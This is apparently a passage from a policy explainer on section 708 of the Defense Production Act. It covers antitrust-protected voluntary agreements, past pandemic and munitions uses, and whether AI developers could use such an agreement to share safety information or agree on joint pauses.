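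Before an agreement takes effect, the sponsoring official must certify that it is necessary. The Attorney General must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. An agreement lasts five years, and the government can renew it by repeating these steps. Companies may adopt more detailed "plans of action" under an agreement.

The defence covers federal antitrust law and similar state laws, but the company has to prove that it followed the rules and stayed within the agreement. It loses the defence if its opponent shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law. A company can also defend itself against a breach-of-contract claim if the breach was mainly due to carrying out the agreement during an emergency.

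Davidson's June text would remove some of these precautions. It would delete the statutory rules on public notice, transcripts and who attends the meetings that develop an agreement, although agencies could keep similar rules in their regulations. It would also drop the ten-day minimum for consulting the antitrust authorities before approaching companies. These changes would save time in a crisis, but outsiders would have a weaker guarantee of learning what competitors had discussed.

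The government has long used voluntary agreements to secure ships and tankers for the military. During the pandemic, FEMA sponsored one that let manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies share information and coordinate deliveries under its supervision. Trump delegated the necessary powers in March 2020, but the agreement did not take effect until August, when the worst of the early shortages had passed. FEMA later acknowledged that it might have had too few trained staff to manage its DPA work, according to the Congressional Research Service.

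Trump's June 2026 finding applied section 708 to munitions. Missile makers often depend on the same few suppliers for parts such as rocket motors. Under a section 708 agreement, they could compare their needs and decide together which orders a supplier should fill first. The finding allowed officials to start consulting companies, but did not by itself protect any company. A lapse in December would not cancel the finding, but it would suspend the Act's definition of "national defense", which is not among the four exempt provisions. A court would presumably keep using the old definition.

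### A voluntary agreement for AI developers

No agency appears to have proposed a section 708 agreement for sharing AI safety information, and the idea has received little public discussion. Such an agreement could let developers tell each other about dangerous test results, new ways to defeat safeguards and attempts to steal model weights. Officials could base the finding that section 708 requires on AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure or on the risk of biological weapons.

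Developers may not need the protection for all of this. Antitrust law does not forbid competitors from warning each other about a security flaw, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in 2025 to share some information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats. But that act does not clearly cover a test of whether a model can help design a virus, and, like the DPA, it expires on 11 December.

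Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. Medical distributors received one within days in April 2020. A letter is much faster to get than a voluntary agreement, but it does not stop a customer or a rival from suing.

The antitrust protection would matter most if developers wanted to agree on conduct as well as share information. They might promise not to release any model that failed a common test, or to pause training together after a serious incident. A joint pause would reduce the supply of a product, and antitrust law treats that kind of agreement most severely. It would also fit poorly under section 708, which is meant for agreements that develop preparedness programmes and expand production. The Attorney General would have to conclude that no milder arrangement, such as sharing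 information, could achieve the same purpose.

A section 708 agreement would bind only the developers that joined it, and the government could not use the section to make a company join or disclose a test result. A developer that wanted to release its model early could stay out, which would put pressure on the others to leave. The agreement would not protect members under foreign competition law, such as the European Union's, and would have no effect on Chinese developers. The public might not learn what the companies had told each other, since officials could keep sensitive meetings and records closed.
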